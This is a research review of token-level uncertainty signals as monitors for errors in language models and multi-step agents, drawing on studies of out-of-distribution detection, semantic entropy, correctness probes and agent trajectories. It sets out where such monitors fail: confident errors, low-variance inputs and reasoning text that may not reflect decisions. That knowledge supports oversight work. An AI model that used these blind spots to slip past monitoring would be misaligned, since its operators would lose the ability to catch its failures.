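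One possible fix is to train the model to be uncertain on examples of unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most kinds of new object, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of object in altered images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes a monitor that checks for the internal features the network normally relies on, because an image can look valid and lead to a confident output even when those features are missing.

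### When unfamiliar data look more probable

A classifier's probabilities are about labels, so it may seem better to use the probability of the input itself. Generative models, including language models, estimate this probability, and one might naturally expect them to give lower probability to data unlike their training data.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that, for several pairs of image datasets, a model's surprisal was lower on unfamiliar images than on new images of the kind it was trained on. In one test, a generative model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 bits per dimension, which is the average surprisal of each colour value in a pixel, and the house numbers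 scored 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the total surprisal of a house number was on average about 3,300 bits lower than that of a new CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern, and averaging five copies of Glow did not correct it. The pattern did not hold in reverse, since a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images lower surprisal.

The explanation is that the house numbers vary less. Consider a model that has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Data from that same curve have an average surprisal of 1.42 nats. Data from a narrower curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, have an average surprisal of only 1.04 nats, because they stay near the peak where the model's density is highest. Nalisnick and colleagues extend this reasoning to images. If the training data $p^*$ and the unfamiliar data $q$ have the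 same mean $x_0$, the difference in average log-likelihood is approximately:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

The second derivative $\nabla^2$ measures how the log-likelihood curves around the mean, and the $\Sigma$ terms are the covariances of the two datasets. Near a peak the curvature is negative. If the unfamiliar data $q$ also vary less than the training data $p^*$, the difference in covariance is negative too, so the product is positive and the unfamiliar data look more probable. The formula is a local approximation, and the researchers worked it out fully only for a simplified version of Glow, but it fits other observations. Turning images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood, and images of a single constant colour had the highest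 likelihood.

If an unfamiliar tool prints the same error line 500 times, a language model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly. Average surprisal over the log is then very low, even though the tool is new to the model and has failed.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the problem to what they call background statistics. In pictures of clothing, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. In bacterial DNA, likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which says little about whether the species is new. Their remedy compares two models:

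$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

The model $p_\theta$ is trained on the normal data. The background model $p_{\theta_0}$ is trained on copies in which the values at randomly chosen positions, usually 10% to 20% of them, have been replaced. This damages the meaningful patterns but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. If both models capture those statistics equally well, their effect cancels in the ratio $p_\theta(x)/p_{\theta_0}(x)$, and a low ratio then suggests unfamiliar data.

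| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of bacteria discovered before 2011 | DNA of bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The gains on images are very large, since an AUROC of 0.089 means the ranking was almost completely reversed. The gain is modest on DNA, which resembles text more than images do because it is a sequence of discrete symbols. The method needs a second model and some examples of unfamiliar data for tuning, although simulated examples can replace real ones.

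The ratio's performance depends heavily on the background model. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), its AUROC for images of house numbers was 0.95 when the background model's training images were altered in one way and 0.05 when they were altered randomly. Even with the better background model, the AUROC fell to 0.31 when the house-number images were 1.8 times as bright.

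More basically, likelihood alone cannot settle whether data are unfamiliar, because the answer depends on what other source they might have come from. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives the points 2 and −2 the same likelihood. Yet the unfamiliar source is about 7 times as likely as the familiar one to produce a 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce a −2. A likelihood ratio can tell these points apart, but only if its background model resembles the unfamiliar data that turn up, and an agent's operator rarely knows in advance what those will be.

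Work on the problem continues, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026). *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the main remedies, including likelihood ratios, still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers and discard the rest.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) gives more direct evidence from language models that write summaries and other text in response to an input. Perplexity tracked output quality reasonably well when inputs were like the training data, but it was unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, where combining it with a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) score worked much better. This is a problem for a monitor based on token-level surprise, because unfamiliar inputs are where it is most needed.

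### Two sources of uncertainty

Even when predictions spread out, the third premise requires the spread to differ from the spread during healthy work. Some uncertainty, called aleatoric, is inherent in the task. For example, an agent may call a temporary directory `build` or `out`, and no amount of knowledge would settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as with the release number in the build-repair example, which the agent could have looked up in the project's history. Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that the agent is outside its competence.

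In theory the two can be separated by considering many versions of a model, each with parameters $\Theta$ that fit the training data. If $q$ is the distribution over these versions, the uncertainty of their averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(y \mid x,\Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(p(y \mid x,\Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

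The first part is the average entropy of the individual versions, and the second measures how much they disagree. Suppose two versions each give `build` and `out` a probability of 0.5. The total is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. Now suppose one version gives 0.99 to release 2.1 and 0.01 to release 3.0, and the other gives the reverse. The average is again 0.5 for each option and the total is again 0.69 nats, but about 0.64 nats of that comes from disagreement.

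A single forward pass uses one set of parameters, so there is no disagreement to measure. If the deployed model gives probability 0.5 to each of two release numbers, its entropy is the same as for the two directory names. Sampling more answers doesn't help either, because every sample comes from the same parameters. Semantic entropy removes differences in wording, but the remaining uncertainty can still be of either kind.

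To catch most failures with few false alarms, a monitor therefore needs a score that rises well beyond its normal variation when the agent fails. Suppose the score follows a bell curve on both successes and failures, with the same standard deviation. If failures score one standard deviation higher on average, a monitor limited to a 1% false-alarm rate catches only 9% of them. It catches 37% with a gap of two standard deviations and 75% with a gap of three. Keeping separate statistics for commands and reasoning can widen the gap by removing variation unrelated to failure.

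### The case for surprise

These objections count most against using surprise to detect unfamiliarity, which matters to an operator as a way to tell whether the agent is failing. Dario and colleagues argue that scores computed from a model's outputs should not count as OOD detection, because an unusual score may come from an unusual input or from the model's poor handling of an ordinary one, and the score does not show which. They class maximum softmax probability and the energy score as monitors of the model's own failures and would evaluate them against whether its predictions were correct. On this view, surprise can be useful even if the first two premises are often false, since a hard problem of a familiar type may raise entropy and also lead to an error.

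In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability as a baseline score and tested it separately for detecting errors and OOD inputs. They also warned that the probability is misleading on its own. A classifier can give a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, but the score is still useful if correct answers tend to get 0.99. Researchers have struggled to replace this baseline with more elaborate methods. Even Li and colleagues, who reject the reasoning behind it, report that simple scores of this kind tend to match the best results on OOD benchmarks.

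Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across their 54 combinations and found that the monitors ranked differently at detecting errors than at detecting OOD images. They also found that a monitor caught slightly more errors when they defined its normal range using only training images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Someone building a monitor for an agent could likewise leave failed trajectories out of the data that define normal behaviour.

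Another defence is to accept that an alarm may signal only novelty, and to add a second stage that checks whether the novelty matters. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose out-of-distribution detection as the first layer of a monitor for agents. When it fires, a second layer shows a human operator how the agent is responding, for example through its written reasoning. In their example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. A pressure reading unlike anything in the training data triggers an alarm, but the operator sees that the agent has recognised a possible leak and responded cautiously, and lets it continue.

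Under the proposal, a false alarm prompts a closer look. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge large gaps: OOD detectors can produce many false alarms, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and human review is too slow where decisions must be immediate. They have not yet tested the framework in experiments. The second layer examines only the cases that the first one flags, so it cannot catch an agent's failure on a task that looks familiar.

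Other methods try to estimate missing knowledge directly. The simplest is an ensemble, in which several separately trained models make the same prediction. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, one classifier's maximum probability detected images of digits among images of clothing with an AUROC of 0.73, while an ensemble of five reached 0.84 and one of twenty reached 0.86. On bacterial DNA the gain was smaller, from 0.63 to 0.70 with twenty classifiers. Most of the benefit came from the first few models, but token signals need little extra computation, and running even five large language models at every step of an agent's work would lose that advantage.

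The master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) tests an approach that needs less computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Li replaces the router's fixed choice with a probability distribution over choices, so only a small part of the model has to be probabilistic. This improved calibration and OOD detection in a model with 3 billion parameters. Because the method changes the model itself, only those who control the weights can use it.

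Better estimates of a model's missing knowledge can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. As training data accumulate, fewer versions of a model fit them, and the remaining versions disagree less. In a small experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that adding familiar data made this disagreement worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The added data reduced uncertainty about the model's parameters but provided no information about what lay outside its three categories.

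What survives is a weaker claim than the original conclusion: surprise is evidence about failure, and its strength has to be measured in each setting. A form of Bayes' rule shows what to measure:

$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{success})} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 build repairs, one alarm threshold had a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. An alarm therefore multiplied the odds of failure by 3.5, which raised the probability of failure from 1 in 5 to almost 1 in 2. That factor is specific to that agent, those projects and that threshold. On projects where both rates were 30%, the factor would be 1 and an alarm would carry no information. If most failures were confident errors, the factor could fall below 1, and an alarm would mean that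 failure was less likely.

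## Predicting errors in single answers and reasoning

Researchers can most easily measure how well surprise predicts errors when a model answers one question at a time, because they can check each answer against a known solution. In most of these tests, uncertainty signals predict errors better than chance. But the best signals require repeated sampling, and all of them miss some errors that the model makes with high confidence.

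### Short factual answers

Phillips and colleagues compared several risk scores on three sets of 1,000 questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). Four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered each question once at a temperature of 0.1, and another language model judged whether the answer was correct. To estimate semantic entropy, the researchers had each model write ten more answers at a temperature of 1. They kept 15% of the questions for testing, so each AUROC rests on about 150 answers and could easily be off by 0.03 or 0.04. On TriviaQA the results were:

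| Model | Correct answers | AUROC of mean surprisal | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.664 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.632 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.504 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.783 | 0.823 |

Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers fairly well in all four models. Mean surprisal, which takes almost no extra computation, averaged 0.65 and was no better than chance for Gemma. Part of the gap comes from uncertainty about wording, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also identifies as a weakness of averages over tokens. The gap was smaller on the harder questions, where semantic entropy averaged 0.76 on BioASQ and 0.70 on MedicalQA, against 0.66 and 0.62 for mean surprisal. Most of the favorable results on short answers therefore come from semantic entropy, which requires generating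 ten extra answers per question.

Even the best of these AUROCs implies only modest detection at a strict threshold. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 26% of wrong answers at an AUROC of 0.884 and about 4% at 0.65.

### Whole solutions and the shape of uncertainty

Token signals do better on some longer answers. *REWIND* (2026) found that mean token entropy predicted which solutions were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.746, across repeated solutions to MATH500, a set of competition problems. The mean did better than the highest entropy at any token or the largest jump between neighbouring tokens. The test pools easy and hard problems, so part of the result may come from recognising hard problems. That would help a monitor choose which tasks to escalate, but not which of two attempts at the same task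 to trust.

Peaks may do worse because different kinds of token have very different entropies. In the five models covered by *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), the mean entropy of words that carry meaning was 8 to 17 times that of digits. The highest peak in a solution will therefore tend to fall on a word, even if the mistake is in a number.

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether the shape of the entropy curve across the steps of a solution predicts errors better than a single entropy value. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one step-by-step solution to each of 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. After every step, Zhao had the model finish the solution five times and computed the entropy of the five final numbers. This entropy measures uncertainty about the answer rather than the next token, and computing it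 takes about 25 short completions, or about 1,500 tokens, per problem.

In 221 of the 300 solutions, the entropy never rose from one step to the next by more than a tiny tolerance. The model got 68.8% of these right, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. Accuracy was 50.8% with one rise and 28.6% with two or more. The size of the rises made no difference to accuracy. Neither did the total fall in entropy from start to finish, since the model sometimes settled quickly on a wrong number. An alarm that fired on any rise would have caught 42 of the 111 wrong answers, with false alarms on 37 of the 189 right ones. The odds of an error when it fired would have been about 1.9 times the odds across all 300 solutions.

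Zhao also tested each signal as a filter that kept the 73.7% of problems ranked safest. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 68.8% using the shape of the curve, but only to 65.2% using the entropy after the last step. This advantage nearly disappears when averaged over all possible shares of problems kept. The area under the curve of error rate against share answered, where lower is better, was 0.311 for shape, 0.313 for final entropy and 0.310 for solution length. Sampling three complete solutions and keeping the problems on which they agreed most gave 70.6% accuracy for only about 830 tokens per problem.

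The gap between the two groups of solutions varied widely in size but always had the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of the numbers. The gap was 21.9 percentage points in the first 300 problems, but averaged 9.1 points over three random seeds and was 11.5 points on the full GSM8K test. It was 33.3 points on the harder MATH-500, and 34.7 points for a Mistral model on GSM8K.

### Calibration at later steps

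The same study reports that token confidence becomes less calibrated as reasoning goes on. Zhao converted the mean log-probability of each step's tokens into a confidence between 0 and 1, then compared it with how often the final answer was right. Expected calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence.

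This is weak evidence that the probabilities themselves get worse. The trend over the eight steps is not statistically significant (p = 0.45). Zhao's conversion formula also put all the first-step confidences between 0.802 and 0.818, and the average hardly changed at later steps. With confidence near 0.81 and 63% of answers correct, the calibration error has to be about 0.18.

By the same arithmetic, an error of 0.312 means that only about half of the solutions with an eighth step were right. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the calibration error could grow even if token probabilities were as informative at step eight as at step one. Still, anyone who reads such a confidence as a probability of success will overestimate how often long solutions are right, because the confidence stays at 0.81 while the true success rate falls.

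### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) used true token signals to study when a failure becomes detectable. It describes two ways a chain of reasoning can fail. In committed failure, the model settles early on a wrong path, so uncertainty near the start is informative and later tokens mostly add noise. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and each further stretch of text helps separate failures from successes. One wrong solution that Jiang and colleagues plotted fits the second description because its running mean entropy stayed high throughout.

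To tell the two apart, Thoria and colleagues took one solution per question and computed five signals at each token, including entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities. They trained classifiers to predict failure from the mean and maximum of each signal over the first 128 tokens, over longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole solution. They scored each classifier by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the failure rate.

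The researchers examined 23 pairings of a model with a set of mathematics, science or coding problems. In 14 of them, an opening portion of the solution predicted failure better than the whole solution did, which they took as a sign of committed failure. The other nine showed persistent uncertainty. The same model could appear in both groups. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, showed persistent uncertainty on GSM8K and committed failure on MATH-500.

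Across the 14 committed combinations, the best opening beat the whole solution by an average of only 0.013 in PR-AUC, and most of the individual differences could have been chance. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations, but 14 of those successes were guaranteed because the team had classed a combination as committed only if some opening beat the whole solution. In the committed combinations, the opening gave about as much warning as the whole solution, so a tripwire would lose little by firing early.

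Token signals from a single solution were much weaker predictors than agreement among many solutions. Three models each answered the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond 15 times. The PR-AUC was about 0.42 for the token signals of a single solution and about 0.78 for the rate of agreement. Adding the token signals to the agreement rate raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, but with so few questions, this gain is too small to be certain. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will give consistent answers.

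Thoria and colleagues also found that the level of uncertainty predicted failure better than the shape of its curve, whereas Zhao found the reverse. Zhao measured entropy across a set of sampled answers, while Thoria and colleagues measured the entropy of the next token.

### Confident errors and the floor on risk

All of these methods rely on wrong answers looking less certain than correct ones. Qwen3-4B has a cluster of trivia answers with near-zero semantic entropy, and some of them are wrong. No threshold can separate the wrong answers in this cluster from the correct ones, because they have the same score.

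A cluster of answers tied at the lowest semantic entropy limits how far a monitor can reduce the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 answers have a semantic entropy of exactly zero, and 45 of those 300 are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 300, so 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. An operator who needs an error rate of 5% can't get it from this score without rejecting every answer.

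Phillips and colleagues found a floor of this kind when Ministral 8B answered the BioASQ questions. Using 150 questions, they chose the threshold that accepted as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted answers below a target. They then tested it on 150 new questions. The entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly every answer. When the target was strict, the error rate on the new questions was well above it.

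Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 on the same data, among the better results in the study, so a good AUROC does not rule out a high floor on the error rate. The problem varies by model. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached error rates below 15% while still accepting a useful share of answers.

### Errors on questions that the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. This excludes errors that come from having learned a false fact, which a model can be expected to repeat with confidence. The researchers took questions from TriviaQA and a similar set, Natural Questions, and kept those the model got right in all six attempts. They then added an introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and selected the questions the model now got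 wrong.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated these errors from an equal number of correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, were more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the errors from the original Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

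Particular questions seem to trigger confident errors repeatedly. This suggests that these figures aren't just noise, although some errors will fall on the wrong side of any threshold when two groups overlap. Simhi and colleagues tested this by comparing two different introductions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that led to a confident error with either introduction did so with both. Random selections of the same number of errors overlapped by less than 4%. The study can't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose introductions that would cause mistakes.

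Yeom and colleagues looked for an explanation in the token probabilities. They added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted answer, including alternative spellings such as those of Saint Basil's Cathedral. They counted a wrong answer as a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up 16% of wrong answers in instruction-tuned models with about 1 billion parameters, 41% in a Qwen model with 72 billion, and 47% in a Llama model with 70 billion.

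In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with an acceptable token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model was likely to continue with "Smith", so commitment failures do not establish that the largest models had the right answer at hand in almost half of their errors. The evidence is clearer when even the first token belonged to a wrong answer, which happened in between 3% and 10% of all wrong answers.

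A monitor has some chance of catching these clearer cases. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2 and the model writes something else, the entropy at that token must be at least 0.5 nats. But the warning weakens as instruction-tuned models get larger. The average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. It stayed near 0.30 in models without instruction tuning, which suggests that the tuning contributes to the rise.

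The monitor must also check the right token, and entropy does not reliably identify it. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B. On average, entropy peaked at the token where the answer itself began, but that token had the highest entropy in only 20% of individual sentences. The entropy values for right and wrong answers also overlapped heavily.

### When models admit that they do not know

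Readers can recognize some wrong or missing answers without seeing token probabilities, because the model may write "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that research on hallucinations, the usual name for false statements by language models, should count only confident errors. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it that way. Of the 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

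To see which errors detectors catch, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model failed, they rephrased the question and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They sorted the failures into three types:

- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of these variations corrects.
- A confabulation is an error that no variation corrects and about which the model never expresses doubt.
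- Expressed uncertainty covers the remaining questions, which the model never gets right but on which it admits doubt at least once.

They sorted the failures twice, once with instructions that demanded an answer and once with an added instruction that invited the model to write "I don't know". Seven detectors based on uncertainty then scored the responses to the original questions:

| Type of failure | Mean risk score (answer demanded) | Failures missed | Mean risk score ("I don't know" invited) | Failures missed |
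|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.54 | 34.2% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 | 35.6% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty and missed it least often. They had the most trouble with confabulations that the model insisted on even when it could have declined to answer. The average was 50.4%, but results varied widely between the seven detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. Some detectors analyzed the model's wording, some compared repeated samples and some used internal activations. On confabulations, the detectors that used activations did best and those that analyzed wording did worst.

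A high score on a question that the model can't answer is a correct alarm for an operator, even if Kim and colleagues would not call the response a hallucination. But the alarm may be redundant. If the build-repair agent writes that it is unsure which release to install, a program can find that sentence without reading any probabilities.

The result matters more as developers train models to admit ignorance. In the study, inviting the model to write "I don't know" cut the share of failures classed as confabulations from 36% to 4%, with most of the difference shifting to expressed uncertainty. When a model declines questions it would otherwise confabulate answers to, the failures that are easiest to detect disappear, and the remaining errors are mostly confident.

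A model that has learned to decline can still be safer overall. Out of 100 failures, the detectors would miss about 12 of the original 36 confabulations but only about 2 of the remaining 4. But the monitor's recall is lower on the remaining confabulations, so an operator who measured recall on a model that always answered would overestimate it for a model that has learned to decline.

### True-or-false and multiple-choice questions

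Two studies report that token signals fail completely on questions with very short answers, but the way the researchers computed the signals may partly explain both results. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, using 20 to 50 questions per test. In 32 of 35 tests, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C.

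Mudgal concludes that a model can be certain of its tokens but uncertain of its answer. This can happen when the answer follows a long explanation that varies from sample to sample. But if the model writes "D" straight away with a probability above 0.999, as Mudgal reports, five samples should all give D more than 99% of the time. The recorded entropy probably doesn't describe the distribution from which the samples came. Repeated sampling also had limits, because Gemma3-1B tended to repeat the same wrong answer, which kept its semantic entropy near zero.

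In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. They tried to detect wrong answers using mean log-probability, entropy, perplexity and self-certainty, which measures how far the token distribution is from uniform. All four signals caught no errors in any of the models, for an F1 of 0. Wei and colleagues say this was not an implementation error. They explain that the signals were nearly identical for right and wrong answers, so the tuning procedure settled on thresholds that never flagged an answer.

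That explanation is hard to reconcile with the procedure. The researchers chose each threshold to give the highest F1 on a separate set of questions, and between 30% and 41% of the answers were wrong. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.46 to 0.58, so a search for the highest F1 should not have ended at zero. They also report a PR-AUC of 0.000 for the four signals, but even a signal that gave every answer the same score would have a PR-AUC close to the proportion of wrong answers. The zeros therefore look like a data-processing error.

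The alternatives in the study did not clearly work either. Wei and colleagues' own method, which measures how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, had F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.53. The number of tokens in the solution scored between 0.46 and 0.58. Flagging every answer would score about the same.

True-or-false questions may still pose a problem for token-level surprise. After a model has written several sentences in favour of "true", the word "true" is very probable whether or not the argument is sound. Its probability then mainly reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning before it.

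### Probes trained on correctness

The main proposed way to catch confident errors is to add a signal that doesn't measure uncertainty. Phillips and colleagues trained a correctness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations just before the model starts to answer. Unlike their semantic entropy probe, it learns from examples labelled right or wrong. Among Qwen's answers with zero semantic entropy, the correctness probe's scores varied widely, and wrong answers often received higher risk scores.

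A second classifier combined the probe with one of the uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA the AUROCs were:

| Model | Semantic entropy alone | Probe alone | Probe with mean surprisal | Probe with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.826 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.796 |

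Adding the probe to semantic entropy helped with Qwen and Gemma but lowered the AUROC for Llama and Ministral. One likely reason is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions, so the combination may have given the probe too much weight.

The benefit was clearer at strict error targets. When Ministral answered the BioASQ questions, combining the probe with semantic entropy lowered the minimum achievable error rate and kept the rate on new questions closer to the target. On MedicalQA, where every model got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, adding the probe did not reliably help meet such targets.

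Adding mean surprisal to a probe made little difference, changing the AUROC by between −0.009 and +0.015 across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Mean surprisal is therefore most useful where nobody has trained a probe.

Training a probe took about 700 labelled questions for each model and dataset, plus another 150 to set the threshold. It also requires access to the model's activations, and each new model needs its own probe because its activations differ. Trivia answers are easy to label because a second model can compare each one with a reference. Labelling an agent's trajectory requires finding out whether a long piece of work succeeded. The training examples must also include enough failures, and an agent that fails on 5% of its tasks would provide only 35 in 700 trajectories.

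## Token signals in multi-step agents

An agent can fail after a hundred good steps or succeed after several bad ones, so failure is harder to predict for a trajectory than for a single answer. Researchers have used token signals to predict whether an agent's next action will go wrong and whether the whole task will fail. The signals predict errors in the next action fairly well, but they predict task failure much less reliably, especially early in a run.

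### From single answers to trajectories

Small risks add up over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the agent never corrects, a 50-step run succeeds only about 60% of the time. But agents can also recover, since an error message or a user's reply may supply the fact they lacked. An agent that is highly uncertain at step 5 can ask a useful question at step 6.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, split the uncertainty of a trajectory into parts. If $A_i$ is the agent's action at step $i$ and $O_i$ is the observation that follows, the total is:

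$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i \mid \text{history}) + U(O_i \mid \text{history}, A_i)\,\big]$$

An agent's token probabilities cover only the action terms, so they leave out uncertainty from vague requests and unreliable tools. Because entropy is never negative, its sum over steps can only grow, even while the agent is learning what it needs to know. Most monitors therefore average over steps.

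Oh and colleagues found that mean surprisal and mean entropy predicted failure poorly on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.66. The highest values came from Kimi on telecom tasks, where it succeeded 96.5% of the time, so they are based on very few failures.

Tools can also introduce errors. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) measures a model's surprisal at a tool's response twice, once given only the tool's specification and once given the whole trajectory. The response from a crashed tool can have high surprisal given the specification alone. A flight date in the correct format but the wrong month has high surprisal only when the model is also given the user's request. A monitor that scores only the agent's own tokens does not directly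 measure either problem.

Entropy can fall after a tool call even if the tool did not help. *AlphaDiana* (2026) examined Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics and science questions and found that entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long, incorrect trajectories had low entropy throughout.

### Reasoning text and tool calls

Averaging token entropy also mixes high-entropy reasoning with low-entropy tool calls. Grotov and Malykh compared 250 successful and 250 failing cases from a coding agent. The failing cases had higher entropy in the reasoning but lower entropy in the tool call.

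Averaging entropy across a step's reasoning and action phases can cancel the signal. Suppose each step has equal numbers of reasoning and action tokens, with mean entropies of 0.60 nats for reasoning and 0.15 for action in successful steps, and 0.65 and 0.10 in failing steps. The overall mean is 0.375 nats in both cases, so a monitor that averages the whole step cannot distinguish successful steps from failing ones. In Grotov and Malykh's tests, keeping the phases separate raised AUROC by about 0.05 on each of three datasets.

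The higher entropy in failing reasoning fits the results of *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which examined failed terminal tasks by a small Qwen model. Annotators had marked the text that caused each failure, and 72% of these passages lay above the 80th percentile of entropy for their run, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. The most uncertain tokens were mostly in reasoning text. High entropy therefore helps locate a mistake within a failed run, but these results don't show that failed runs contain more high-entropy passages than successful ones.

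The lower entropy in failing tool calls is harder to generalize. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) found the opposite in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*). They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as banking and travel booking, and counted a step as wrong if its calls did not match the reference solution. On ordinary tasks, higher entropy in the tool call predicted an error with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80.

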